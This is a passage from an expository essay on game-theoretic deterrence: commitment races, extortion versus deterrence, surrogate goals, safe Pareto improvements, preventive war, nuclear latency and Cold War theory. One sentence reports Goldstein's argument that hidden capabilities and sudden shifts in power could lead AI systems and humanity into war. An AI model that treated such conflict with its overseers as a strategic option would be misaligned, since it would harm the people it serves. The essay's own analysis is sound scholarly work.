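This is the size condition with $f$ in place of $q$, and the two probabilities can be far apart. The table compares four small states. In each case, the island is worth 3 to the large state and the cable is worth 5.

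| The small state | $q$, once it has made the threat | $f$ | Target that chooses acts | Target that chooses policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluffs | 0 | 0 | Lands | Lands |
| Installs the device only if it expects it to work | 1 | 0 | Stays at home | Lands |
| Installs the device without considering the target's policy | 1 | 1 | Stays at home | Stays at home |
| Can sell the copper at a profit | 1 | 1 | Stays at home | Stays at home |

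Refusing to give way works only against the second small state, which commits to its threat because it expects the target to give way. A threatener that punishes for profit, out of spite or to impress other challengers will still punish a target that refuses.

Refusal also fails against threateners who cannot tell their targets apart. Suppose a blackmailer writes to thousands of people, demands $1,000 from each, and spends $10 on carrying out the threat against each one who refuses. This is profitable as long as more than about 1 per cent of them give in. A lone refuser suffers the damage without making the scheme unprofitable. The letters would stop only if nearly everyone reasoned in the same way and refused.

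A threatener can also choose a policy, such as punishing every refusal even at a loss to itself, so that targets have no reason to adopt a policy of refusing. The outcome then depends on which side adapts to the other.

### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that look only at expected consequences and don't care whether someone arranged their options to exploit them. He argues that such agents will want to commit themselves as early as possible. He calls them both "bullies" and "cowards", because they threaten anyone likely to yield and give in to credible threats themselves. Reputation usually restrains them, but when the stakes are high enough it doesn't, and the agent that commits first can dictate terms to the one that commits second.

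The danger is that both states commit before either learns what the other has done. Suppose the large state can give its fleet orders that nobody can recall, and the small state can install its device. If the small state learns of the orders before installing the device, it does not install it and loses the island. If the large state learns of the device before giving the orders, it does not invade. If both commit without knowing about the other, the troops land and the device cuts the cable, which gives the large state −2 and the small state −7, the worst result for each.

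Both states may still think the risk is worth taking. The large state expects that if it waits, the small state will install the device tomorrow and leave it with 0. If $d$ is the chance that the device is already there, giving the orders has an expected value of $3 - 5d$, which is better than 0 whenever $d$ is below 60 per cent. The small state expects to end up at −6 if it does nothing. If $c$ is the chance that the large state has already given its orders, installing the device has an expected value of $-7c$, which is better than −6 whenever $c$ is below about 86 per cent. If each state thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the other has already acted, both commit.

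A small cost makes this gamble more tempting. If the device started a war that left the large state at −997, the large state would give the orders only if it believed $d$ was below 0.3 per cent. Commitments should therefore collide more often when the threats are small, though each collision does less damage.

Kokotajlo adds that who commits "first" depends on what each agent has learned about the other when it commits, rather than on clock time. An agent that can work out another's commitments by thinking about it may therefore have a reason to commit before it has thought very much. All the agents would do better if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by not waiting. Kokotajlo hopes that very capable agents will see this trap, but he points out that the pressure to commit early applies before they have had time to become wise about it. He offers these strong claims tentatively,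 as "vaguely stated and weakly held".

The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that each side refuse to simulate the other until it has made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author now claims only that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two demands from turning into a disaster.

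### Extortion, deterrence and unfair offers

A target that ignored every threat would also ignore threats from neighbours that were only defending themselves, and those neighbours may be the most willing to fight. The target would do better to ignore extortion and respect legitimate deterrence, if it could tell them apart.

The ultimatum game shows why it is hard to say when a rational target should ignore a threat. One player proposes how to divide 10 units, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A responder who judges each offer on its own accepts 1 unit, since 1 is better than 0. If the responder is known to reject anything below 5, they will usually get 5. But this policy is itself a threat to leave both players with nothing, and a responder could use the same kind of threat just as well to demand 9.

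One option is to define a threat as extortion if complying with it would leave the target worse off than some baseline, in which case whether a threat counts as extortion depends on the baseline chosen.

| Baseline | "Pay or I publish" | "Land and I cut the cable" | "Offer me at least 5" | "Offer me at least 9" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The status quo | Extortion | Legitimate | Legitimate | Legitimate |
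| What the target would have if the threatener did not exist | Extortion | Extortion | Legitimate | Legitimate |
| An equal share of whatever is in dispute | Extortion | Depends on whether the island is in dispute | Legitimate | Extortion |

The blackmailer fails every test. The small state passes the first test, because a large state that complies keeps everything it had, but fails the second, because the large state could take the island if the small state did not exist. Neither test's baseline rules out a demand for 9 units, because a proposer left with 1 unit still has more than the 0 it started with. A baseline of equal shares does rule out that demand, but it doesn't help if the large state claims that the grandparents of the small state's citizens stole the island.

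Another approach is to ask whether the threatener would carry out the act even if doing so could not influence anyone. Selling the copper passes this test, so announcing it is more of a warning than a threat. The test identifies the threats that a policy of refusal cannot prevent, but it is far too strict as a test of legitimacy, since the automatic device and the responder who insists on half both fail it.

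Even agents that want only a fair share can disagree about what it is. Kokotajlo imagines two that have committed to punishing bullies but take different definitions of fairness from bargaining theory. Suppose they have ten barrels of oil to divide, and the first can use all ten but the second only five. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them five barrels each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could have got, so the first receives 6.67 barrels and the second 3.33. If the first agent uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the second uses the Nash solution, they claim 11.67 barrels in total, and each sees the other as a bully.

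A responder can limit the damage from such disagreements by rejecting unfair offers only some of the time. If a proposer wants to keep 6 units out of 10, the responder can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than 5 units and would do better by offering an equal split. If the proposer believes that 6 is fair and insists on it, about five deals in six still go through.

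### Making carried-out threats less harmful

If some threats will be carried out whatever the target's policy, the two sides might agree to make them less destructive. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann suggests that an agent give itself an extra goal that is otherwise unimportant. In his example, Alice fears death threats, so she changes her goals to care even more about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. A blackmailer should now threaten to make the sphere instead, so nobody dies if Alice refuses and the blackmailer carries out the threat.

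According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, from the research group Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), Caspar Oesterheld first proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it in a 2017 post.

A surrogate goal does not make its owner harder to blackmail, and Alice may still hand over her money. Baumann thinks it should leave threats exactly as attractive as before. If it made them less profitable, threateners might punish Alice for adopting it, and they would aim that punishment at her life. If it made them more profitable, she would face more of them. The blackmailer also has to believe that the new goal is real, but Alice has a reason to hide it once she has it. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann adds that neither side may know how attractive the other finds each threat, which makes it hard to keep threats as attractive as they were.

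*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) turned the idea into a formal theory. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off. It is "safe" if this holds no matter how the parties would have played the original game, so nobody has to estimate the chance of a conflict.

In the main example, two countries want the same desert, and each leaves the decision to a representative. Each representative can demand the desert with an army or hold back behind defences, and if both demand it, they go to war. The two parliaments can instead agree to raise no armies and let only their leaders make demands. They also instruct the representatives to treat a clash between leaders as if it were as bad as a war.

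| What the representatives do | Real payoffs with armies | Real payoffs with leaders only | Payoffs the representatives act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same choice as before, so they should make the same demands as often as before. The only difference is that a clash now gives each country 1 instead of −3. Each parliament must make its instruction conditional on the other giving the same one, because a country that disarmed alone would be open to invasion.

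The result depends on two assumptions about the representatives. Removing options that are worse whatever the other side does must not change how they play, and they must play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is more likely to fail, because a representative who secretly acted on the real payoffs would know that a clash between leaders was harmless and would demand the desert every time.

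Simpler agreements often fail because the parties disagree about what would happen otherwise. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, note that if each driver in a game of Chicken expects the other to swerve, neither will agree to toss a coin for who goes first. They show that letting the parties also pay each other makes safe improvements available in many more games. In one version of Chicken, this reduces each driver's loss in a crash from 9 to 2 and makes no other outcome worse for either. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) uses "renegotiation" instead. Each side submits a program that bargains as it otherwise would, but switches to a better outcome if the two programs are about to clash.

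In the island case, the large state could lay a dummy cable and bind its admirals to treat its loss like the loss of the real one. The small state would then threaten the dummy instead, which would deter the admirals just as well. But this could save at most a cable worth 5, which may not justify the effort. Such arrangements can save far more when the threatened punishment is a war.

### Ignoring small threats

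With the island worth 3, a policy of ignoring the threat is worthwhile if $f$, the chance that the small state carries it out, is below $3/C$, where $C$ is the loss from the punishment. That threshold is 60 per cent for a cable worth 5, but only 1 per cent for a loss of 300. Suppose the large state thinks that 30 per cent of small states would cut the cable whatever its policy was, and that the rest would do so 5 per cent of the time because they misjudged its policy. Then $f$ is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 33.5 per cent. If the cable is worth 5, the average loss from ignoring the threat is about 1.7, which is less than the island is worth. If the cable is worth 10, the average loss is about 3.4, and the large state should leave the island alone.

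When the threatened cost is small, the target also risks less by proving that it intends to refuse. A state can recover from losing a cable or two while showing its neighbours that threats do not work on it, but a state that tries to show this by defying a nuclear threat may not survive the first attempt.

But more threateners will have an ordinary reason to carry out a small punishment, which raises $f$. A small state facing a stubborn neighbour should therefore focus more on finding a buyer for the copper than on building a better device.

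## When a rival can build the same capability

A buyer for the copper gives the small state a reason to cut the cable, but the large state can still sink the boats in harbour before landing. A threatened state can therefore disarm the threatener first, instead of complying or absorbing the punishment.

Let $d$ now stand for what disarming costs the target, and suppose that disarming always works. Complying is worth 0, challenging under the threat is worth $sG - qC$, and disarming the threatener before challenging is worth

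$$sG - d$$

Deterrence therefore needs both $qC$ and $d$ to exceed $sG$. Suppose the expected gain is 2, the expected punishment is 5 and disarming costs 1. Challenging under the threat would net the target −3, but disarming first would net it 1. The threat fails even though it is credible and the expected punishment is two and a half times the expected gain. Raising the expected punishment to 5,000 would change nothing, because the target would still disarm first and avoid it.

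The earlier raid on the harbour could miss a boat, and a threat can survive if disarming is unreliable in this way. Let $m$ be the chance that disarming works, and suppose that the target challenges either way and faces the usual punishment if it fails. Disarming is then worth

$$sG - d - (1-m)qC$$

which is $1 - 5(1-m)$ with these numbers. It is better than complying only if $m$ is above 80 per cent, so boats with a slightly better than one-in-five chance of escape are enough to keep the target at home. Severity now matters again. If the expected punishment were 50, a chance of escape just above 2 per cent would do, which is why nuclear powers care so much about weapons that can survive a first attack.

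Disarming can be peaceful. If the large state can lay a spare cable for 1, doing so removes the threat as surely as a raid would.

A target may want to remove a threat even when it has no wish to challenge, because living with the threat is expensive. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, compares the cost of deterring an attacker forever with that of trying to eliminate it. Suppose two patient states together spend 8 per cent of their resources on arms every year, and a war would permanently destroy 5 per cent. At least one of them would then rather fight, even if there were no advantage in attacking. In 1953 President Eisenhower apparently believed that deterrence would work, but he worried that holding off the Soviet Union indefinitely might cost so much that the United States would have to consider whether to "initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate".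 Slantchev likewise finds that leaders may choose war because the military threats needed to avoid it are so expensive. A small threat has an advantage here, since a target that can live with it at little expense has less reason to remove it.

### Threats that nobody has built yet

In March 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that if anyone attacked his country, it would arm itself with nuclear weapons. Yugoslavia had reactors and a small plant for extracting plutonium, but no bomb. It was relying on a latent capability, one it did not yet have but could build.

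The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, describes three ways the ability to build nuclear weapons might deter an enemy. A state can threaten simply to acquire the weapons, which would limit its enemy's freedom of action for years. It can threaten to build a bomb and then use it. Or it can leave its enemy unsure whether it already has one. The first threat is the closest to a small credible cost. Fuhrmann thinks it is easier to believe than a threat of nuclear attack, but that it hurts less and makes it harder to reassure the enemy that restraint will be rewarded.

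Suppose the small state could build a missile that would cost its neighbour 1,000. After a landing, it would have a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, and the work would take so long that the large state gives the loss only half its full weight. The threat is then worth

$$1{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 50$$

today. If the island is worth 20, landing has an expected value of −30, so the large state should stay at home.

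But the same expected loss of 50 is also a reason to attack early. If a raid costing 10 is sure to destroy the missile workshop, raiding and then landing is worth 20 − 10 = 10, which is better than complying. The case for a raid is stronger if the small state is just as likely to build the missile in peacetime. Complying is then worth −50 and landing without a raid −30, so the threat gives the large state no reason to comply. The raid would be worthwhile even if the large state had no interest in the island, because it would avoid an expected loss of 50 at a cost of 10.

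Which of the two reasons prevails depends largely on whether the programme could survive the raid. A state that has just been bombed will probably try harder to build the missile. Suppose its chance of succeeding rises from 10 to 60 per cent if the workshop survives, which makes the expected loss 300. If the workshop has a chance $u$ of surviving, raiding and then landing is worth

$$20 - 10 - 300u$$

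The large state should raid if $u$ is below about 3 per cent. At 5 per cent the raid is worth −5, so the large state should comply, provided it expects the small state not to build the missile in peacetime. Keeping a workshop in a single known building encourages an attack, while spreading the same equipment among several hidden sites can deter one.

The workshop also has to survive an invasion long enough to finish the bomb. If a conquest will take four years and the bomb five, Fuhrmann notes, the attacker can win before it faces nuclear punishment. Germany and the Soviet Union overran Poland in little more than a month in 1939, and probably no non-nuclear state today could build a bomb that fast. Latent weapons are therefore better suited to protecting an outlying island than the country building them. If the large state takes only the island, the engineers on the mainland can keep working.

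Even if the programme survives, the delay gives the target time to stop it by other means. Fuhrmann lists economic sanctions, aid, security guarantees and force. He suggests that economic pressure and an offer to lift sanctions may have persuaded Iran to curb its nuclear programme temporarily in the 2015 agreement.

### When the target can match the threatener

The target may also be able to build the same capability and threaten to retaliate with it. As with the shelled harbour, the threatener then has more to lose by punishing, which can make the original threat less credible.

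Suppose the large state knows that the small state would lose 1 by cutting the cable, but thinks the small state's benefit could be anything from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely. It then puts the probability of punishment at 90 per cent. If the cable is worth 5, the large state's expected loss is 4.5, which is enough to protect an island worth 3.

Suppose the large state buys its own boats and threatens to cut the small state's cable in return, which adds 4 to the small state's expected cost of punishing. The small state will then punish only if its benefit exceeds 5. The chance of punishment falls to 50 per cent and the large state's expected cost falls to 2.5, so the large state lands. To restore deterrence, the small state would have to threaten something worth more than 6 to the large state.

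The counter-threat works only if the small state has something comparable to lose. If the small state has no cable, the large state's new boats are useless as a counter-threat.

If the counter-threat is credible, each side can now hurt the other. Whether this makes peace more secure depends on what either side could gain by striking first.

### Why rational rivals fight

War is destructive, so two rational states should both prefer a deal that gives each what it expects to win by fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks what stops them from finding one.

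Suppose states A and B are dividing something worth 1. A would win a war with probability $p$, and fighting would cost them $c_A$ and $c_B$. War is worth $p - c_A$ to A, so A prefers any larger share to fighting. It is worth $1 - p - c_B$ to B, so B will let A have any share below $p + c_B$. Every division in which A's share $x$ satisfies

$$p - c_A < x < p + c_B$$

is better for both than war. If A has a 70 per cent chance of winning and a war would cost each side 0.1, they can agree on any share for A between 0.6 and 0.8.

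This range exists no matter how unequal the two sides are. Its width is $c_A + c_B$, so it is narrow when the costs of war are small. If each side's cost were 0.01, the range would run only from 0.69 to 0.71.

An expected net gain is therefore not enough to explain why a state fought. Fearon has two main explanations for why rational states fight anyway. They may have private information about their strength or determination and a reason to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. He gives less weight to a third, that some prizes cannot be divided, such as a throne claimed by two princes. Powell argues that this is really a problem of trust as well. The princes could avoid the losses of fighting by drawing lots, with odds that matched their chances in a war, but the loser might not accept the result.

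The same model shows when two equally armed rivals can live in peace. Let $p_f$ be A's chance of winning if it attacks first, and $p_s$ its chance if B does. A division that neither side wants to upset by attacking exists only if

$$p_f - p_s < c_A + c_B$$

Suppose two rivals are dividing a prize worth 1, a war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.15, and whichever side attacks first wins 60 per cent of the time. Attacking is worth 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45 to either side, so both are content with an equal split, which gives them 0.5 each. If the side that attacks first wins 70 per cent of the time, attacking is worth 0.55, and no division can give both sides that much. Both would still prefer an equal split to war, but neither could trust the other not to attack.

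Equal weapons are therefore stabilising only if striking first brings little advantage compared with the cost of war. If a war would cost each side just 0.01, a first-strike advantage of more than two percentage points rules out a stable peace. Repeated dealings don't help when a surprise attack can eliminate the victim, because the victim can't retaliate later.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. In July 1914 European leaders apparently had extreme views about the advantage of striking first, but they had been living at peace with the same weapons. He thinks it more plausible that such advantages narrow the range of possible deals and so make other problems harder to solve. A small change in expectations can then matter a great deal. In Slantchev's example, a state facing an ultimatum prefers to wait unless it thinks an attack is more than 50 per cent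 likely, in which case it prefers to strike first. New information can therefore lead it to start a war even though its goals haven't changed.

### Shifting power and preventive attack

A deal can also fail because one side is getting stronger. The other side may attack now because it expects to face a stronger rival later, which is called a preventive attack. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest".

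While it is still weak, the rising state has a strong incentive to buy off its rival. It can offer concessions now and promise more later, but once it is stronger, it will want to break the promise. According to Fearon, the declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept" after its rival has grown stronger, even if it does not fear an attack.

A model with two periods shows when this leads to war. Suppose the large and small states are also disputing a fishing ground worth 1 a year for two years. The small state is building up its forces, so the large state's chance of winning a war will fall from $p_1$ this year to $p_2$ next year. The model makes these assumptions:

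- Both states know the odds and are neutral about risk.
- The winner of a war gets the whole fishing ground for the rest of the two years.
- A war costs the large state $c$, once, and it gives next year's payoffs a weight of $\delta$.
- Nobody can enforce a promise about next year. The small state will then make a final offer that leaves the large state with only what it could get by fighting, $p_2 - c$.

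If the large state attacks now, it expects $p_1$ this year and the same next year, less the cost of the war. If it waits, the most that the small state can give it this year is the whole fishing ground. It therefore attacks if

$$p_1(1+\delta) - c > 1 + \delta(p_2 - c)$$

The table compares a steep decline with a mild one when $\delta$ is 0.9 and $c$ is 0.1.

| Large state's chance of winning | Value of attacking now | Value of the best peace on offer | Result |
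|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 0.9 to 0.2 | 1.61 | 1.09 | Attacks |
| Falls from 0.6 to 0.5 | 1.04 | 1.36 | Waits |

With the steep decline, even giving the large state the whole fishing ground this year cannot make up for what it will lose next year.

The cost of war has surprisingly little effect on this choice. Rearranging the condition gives

$$p_1(1+\delta) - 1 - \delta p_2 > c(1-\delta)$$

With $\delta$ at 0.9, a war cost of 0.1 counts as only 0.01 in the large state's decision to attack now. The large state loses 0.1 if it attacks, but if it waits, the small state will exploit its reluctance to fight and offer it 0.1 less next year, a loss worth 0.09 today. Attacking therefore only brings the loss forward.

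When the decline is steep, doubling the cost from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the advantage of attacking only from 0.52 to 0.51. Above 0.2, the large state's share next year is already zero and can't fall further, so any extra cost counts in full. The attack stops being worthwhile when the cost reaches 0.71. A threat to cut a cable in response, which might deter an ordinary landing, would do little to deter a preventive attack.

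How far this holds depends on the model. Fearon's version has no final year. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, the declining state attacks when

$$\delta r_2 - r_1 > c(1-\delta)^2$$

The cost of war matters even less here. At the same values of $\delta$ and $c$, the right-hand side is 0.001, while the left-hand side is 0.62 for the steep decline and 0.05 for the mild one, so the declining state attacks in both cases. Even a slightly smaller share each year, continuing indefinitely, adds up to a greater loss than one year's concessions can offset.

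Powell objects that a one-off cost becomes negligible when patient states are fighting over something that lasts forever. In his version, war permanently destroys a fraction of what the states are dividing. The declining state also makes the offers, so it keeps whatever the two sides save by not fighting. If war destroys a tenth, attacking during the mild decline is worth 5.4 and waiting 5.95, so the state waits. With only one of these two changes, it would still attack.

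| Model | Cost of war | Fall from 0.9 to 0.2 | Fall from 0.6 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two periods | 0.1, once | Attacks | Waits |
| Fearon | 0.1, once | Attacks | Attacks |
| Powell | A tenth of the prize, for ever | Attacks | Waits |

All three models agree about the steep decline. In Powell's model, if the states are very patient, a war must permanently destroy about 41 per cent of the prize to restrain a preventive attack under the steep decline, and about 9 per cent under the mild one. A weak state that fears a preventive attack should therefore threaten lasting damage, because losing a cable that engineers can repair in a month will not restrain a neighbour worried about the next thirty years.

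The rising state can also slow or limit its own growth. Fearon points out that it may want to give away some of the sources of its new strength to avoid an attack, and he interprets the old European practice of "compensation" between great powers this way. For example, the small state might let a neutral country hold its missile engines, though this helps only if the small state can't quickly get them back.

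Conceding in small steps can avoid war, even when each concession makes the other side stronger. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that affects who would win a war. They never fight as long as each small concession changes the chance of winning only slightly. War becomes a danger when a piece of territory, such as a mountain pass, would change that chance abruptly. If war would destroy a tenth of the prize, Powell finds that patient states are certain to fight only if the chance of winning would jump by at least 11 percentage points.

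In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects hidden information and shifting power to be serious problems between humans and artificial intelligence (AI) systems, because the systems' abilities are hard to measure and may grow suddenly. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* makes a similar argument about states racing to build such systems.

### Judging what a rival could build

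So far both sides have known the odds, but in practice a target has to guess what its rival could build, how soon, and whether it intends to. Even when the facilities are public, estimates vary. In 1999 the American Defense Intelligence Agency thought Japan could build a crude nuclear device within a year, while other analysts have suggested less than six months or as long as two years. Secret help from abroad makes a country's own facilities a poor guide to what it could build. New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents* mentions a hidden plutonium reactor that North Korea worked on in Syria, and the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's network, which supplied know-how to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

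The rival's own statements don't settle the matter, because it may exaggerate its progress to deter a challenge or hide it to avoid a preventive attack. Even an honest state may not want to prove its strength, since explaining how it would win a war could help its enemy prepare. Fearon therefore thinks states sometimes have to take real risks to be believed. A rising state may even seek a fight to show it is stronger than others realise.

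Keeping an enemy guessing about whether you have a nuclear bomb can worry its commanders without stopping them from attacking, as happened with Iraq in 1991. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Saddam Hussein began a crash programme to build a bomb by April 1991. Fuhrmann describes how General Norman Schwarzkopf, who led the coalition forces, feared that Iraq might already have one. But the coalition launched its ground war on 24 February and liberated Kuwait in four days, weeks before Iraq's deadline.

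Inspection can reduce the doubt, though a threatener may not want to remove it completely. Suppose the large state thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its neighbour has a secret missile workshop. If the workshop exists, landing on the island would cost the large state 1,000. Even staying at home would cost it 500, because the small state could use its missiles to demand concessions. The island is worth 20, and an air campaign that is sure to destroy any workshop would cost 100. If $\pi$ is the probability that the workshop exists, the large state's options are worth:

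- $-500\pi$ if it stays at home
- $20 - 1{,}000\pi$ if it lands
- $20 - 100 = -80$ if it bombs first and then lands.

Staying at home is best only if $\pi$ is between 4 and 16 per cent. At 20 per cent, the large state bombs. Now suppose it sends inspectors who would find a real workshop three times out of four, and they find nothing. The probability falls to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.25}{0.2 \times 0.25 + 0.8} \approx 0.06$$

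so the large state stays at home. But if the inspectors were certain to find any workshop that existed, a clean report would tell the large state that it could land safely. The small state is safest when inspections are good enough to prevent a preventive attack but leave some doubt.

Refusing inspection is weaker evidence of guilt when states with nothing to hide also have reasons to refuse. Fuhrmann cites a model by the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström in which armed and unarmed states both have reasons to remain ambiguous.

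A similar middle range may exist for states that use a nuclear programme to extract concessions. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, argues that the "sweet spot" for bargaining with the United States lies between too little and too much capability. A state far from a bomb has little to offer in return for concessions, while one very close may struggle to convince anyone that it will stop.

More information doesn't always make war less likely. Powell observes that in the 1930s Britain was deeply uncertain about Hitler's aims and made one concession after another. By August 1939 it had learned enough to know that it was unwilling to satisfy him. The foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote days before the war that he saw no way to accommodate Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east.

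### The record of nuclear latency

Countries that could build nuclear weapons but have not done so offer the best evidence on whether latent capabilities deter. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, compiled data for 1939 to 2012 and found that 31 countries had this capacity at some point. *Atomic Ambiguity*, a later study of latency and cooperation, compares that number with the 13 countries that have ever had nuclear weapons.

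It is less clear that the capacity has protected them. Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, tested two rival views, that facilities for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium can act as a "virtual deterrent" and that they attract sanctions and preventive strikes. They compared measures of latency with a range of military and bargaining outcomes and concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". Their results fit the case in which the expected loss of 50 was a reason to attack early.

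Fuhrmann is more optimistic. NSI's *Influence Without Arms* (2025), which summarises a talk he gave, reports that his 20 case studies and statistical work indicate that latent states with restrained programmes tend to gain diplomatic benefits. *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (Fuhrmann, 2026) sets three conditions for success. The state must be able to make the material for a bomb and to convince others that it isn't set on building one, and the stakes must be high enough to make its threat believable. He thinks Germany, Japan and the Netherlands are particularly well placed to meet these conditions.

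The two findings may be compatible, because averages over all latent states could hide a few that meet these conditions. Fuhrmann criticises earlier statistical studies for this, including his own with Tkach, and doubts that they establish cause and effect. A state with dangerous enemies has more reason to develop a latent capability, so it might suffer more coercion than others even if the capability helped to protect it.

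## How this compares with Cold War deterrence theory

Cold War theorists mostly studied states that already had nuclear weapons and could each do the other more harm than any conquest was worth. The classical theory holds that rational states in this position will almost never fight. Kenneth Waltz, the American political scientist who put the claim most strongly, wrote in 1990 that the probability of war between nuclear rivals "approaches zero" as its costs rise. On this view, the main remaining danger is accidental war.

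The condition $qC > sG$ shows why so large a cost is attractive to a threatener, because a catastrophic threat can work with very little credibility. Suppose a challenge is certain to succeed. If retaliation would make the target lose 1,000 times what it could gain, the target is deterred as long as it thinks retaliation is more than 0.1 per cent likely. If it would lose only twice the gain, it must think retaliation is more than 50 per cent likely to be deterred.

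A threat of severe retaliation leaves more room for mistakes about what the target wants than a threat of mild retaliation. If the threatener has underestimated the target's gain tenfold, a 1 per cent chance of severe retaliation can still deter the target, whereas mild retaliation may fail to deter it even if retaliation is certain.

Waltz blamed the war of 1914 partly on leaders who expected to suffer little in fighting it. This is weaker evidence against relying on small costs than it seems, because those leaders also believed they had a great deal to gain or lose. Where there is little to gain, peace does not require a catastrophic threat. Zagare points out that classical deterrence theory cannot easily explain why the United States did not exploit its nuclear superiority in the 1950s, and quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis's remark that it also fails to explain why the United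 States has not conquered Canada. Zagare argues that classical theorists neglected how satisfied a state is with the status quo. A satisfied state needs little deterring, so a small threat may be enough, though it will then be hard to tell whether the threat made any difference.

### Second-strike capability

The classical argument assumes that the deterring state has a second-strike capability, meaning that it could still retaliate after a surprise attack. Suppose one state has 100 missiles in known silos. If a surprise attack would destroy 95 of them and the attacker's defences would stop four of the remaining five, the state can threaten to land only one. Another state, with 16 missiles on a submarine that nobody can find, can threaten to land 12 against the same defences.

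Britain relied on something like the second arrangement. *Minimum Nuclear Deterrence Research* (Giles, Cleary and Ledgerwood, 2003), a study for the American defence department, describes how Britain, France and China managed with at most a few hundred operational weapons each. In the 1970s and 1980s Britain had four submarines, each carrying 16 Polaris missiles. For up to half of each year only one submarine was on patrol, and it would probably have needed all 16 of its missiles to be sure of getting through Moscow's missile defences and destroying the city.

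Weapons that cannot survive an attack give their owner a reason to strike first. British planners saw in the 1950s that the sooner they hit Soviet nuclear forces in Europe, the less damage Britain would suffer. According to Giles and colleagues, they seem to have come close to a doctrine of using nuclear weapons at the start of a conventional war, until those Soviet forces grew so much that the idea became hopeless. In 1998 Britain decided to keep one submarine at sea at all times, because sending one out during a crisis might look like preparation for an attack. The small state in the island case has the same reason to keep its boats permanently at sea.

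### Chicken

A second-strike capability makes retaliation possible, but a rational state might not choose to retaliate. Theorists often studied this problem with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. In the nuclear version, each state either holds back or challenges. Each state ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with state A's ranking listed first.

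| | B holds back | B challenges |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | Status quo: 3, 3 | B wins: 2, 4 |
| A challenges | A wins: 4, 2 | War: 1, 1 |

War is the worst outcome for both, so neither state would challenge if it knew the other was about to. But the status quo is also unstable, because a state that expects the other to hold back does better by challenging. If each state makes a definite choice, the game has only two equilibria, and in both one state wins and the other gives way.

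Zagare criticises the classical theory on this basis. A state that would rather win than keep the status quo holds back only if it expects the other to fight. But a state facing a challenge gets 1 by fighting and 2 by giving way, so a rational one gives way, and a rational challenger knows this. To explain decades of peace between the superpowers, the theory has to treat them as rational when deterred and irrational when threatening mutual destruction.

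Part of the classical claim holds if the states can act unpredictably. Suppose the status quo is worth 0 to each state, winning 3, giving way −6 and war −1,000. If $p$ is the chance that the other state challenges, holding back is worth $-6p$ on average and challenging is worth $3(1-p) - 1{,}000p$. The two are equal when $p$ is about 0.3 per cent. In the equilibrium where both states challenge at that rate, the status quo survives 99.4 per cent of the time and war breaks out about once in 110,000 plays. If war is worth −10 instead, each state challenges 43 per cent of the time, the status quo survives a third of the time and war breaks out in 18 per cent of plays. In this version, higher costs make peace more likely, much as Waltz expected, and small costs deter poorly.

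But here the states move at the same time, so neither has to decide whether to retaliate after seeing an attack. That decision depends on what the victim still has to lose. If the attack has destroyed the victim's cities, the attacker can do little more harm, and even a slight wish for revenge may lead the victim to retaliate. If the attack has hit only missile bases, retaliating would expose the victim's cities to a second attack. Zagare's objection is therefore strongest against threats to answer a limited attack with an unlimited one.

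Threats of nuclear retaliation are even harder to believe when the victim is an ally. Britain came to doubt American protection once Soviet nuclear weapons could reach the United States, reasoning that Washington "would not risk New York to save London". France also thought the American guarantee unreliable, and China concluded that the United States, if exposed to nuclear attack, would not risk Los Angeles to defend Taiwan. In Zagare's theory, too, raising the cost of war can make it harder to protect an ally. Schelling tried to solve this problem with threats that leave something to chance. Another approach is to threaten a smaller punishment, which the threatener could carry out without grave harm to itself.

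### How much is enough?

Governments had to decide how many weapons to build, whether or not theorists could explain why anyone would use them. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, wanted enough for "assured destruction", the ability to destroy a set share of the Soviet Union even after a Soviet first strike. In 1965 he put that share at a quarter to a third of the population and two-thirds of industry. By 1968 he had reduced it to between a fifth and a quarter of the population and half of industry.

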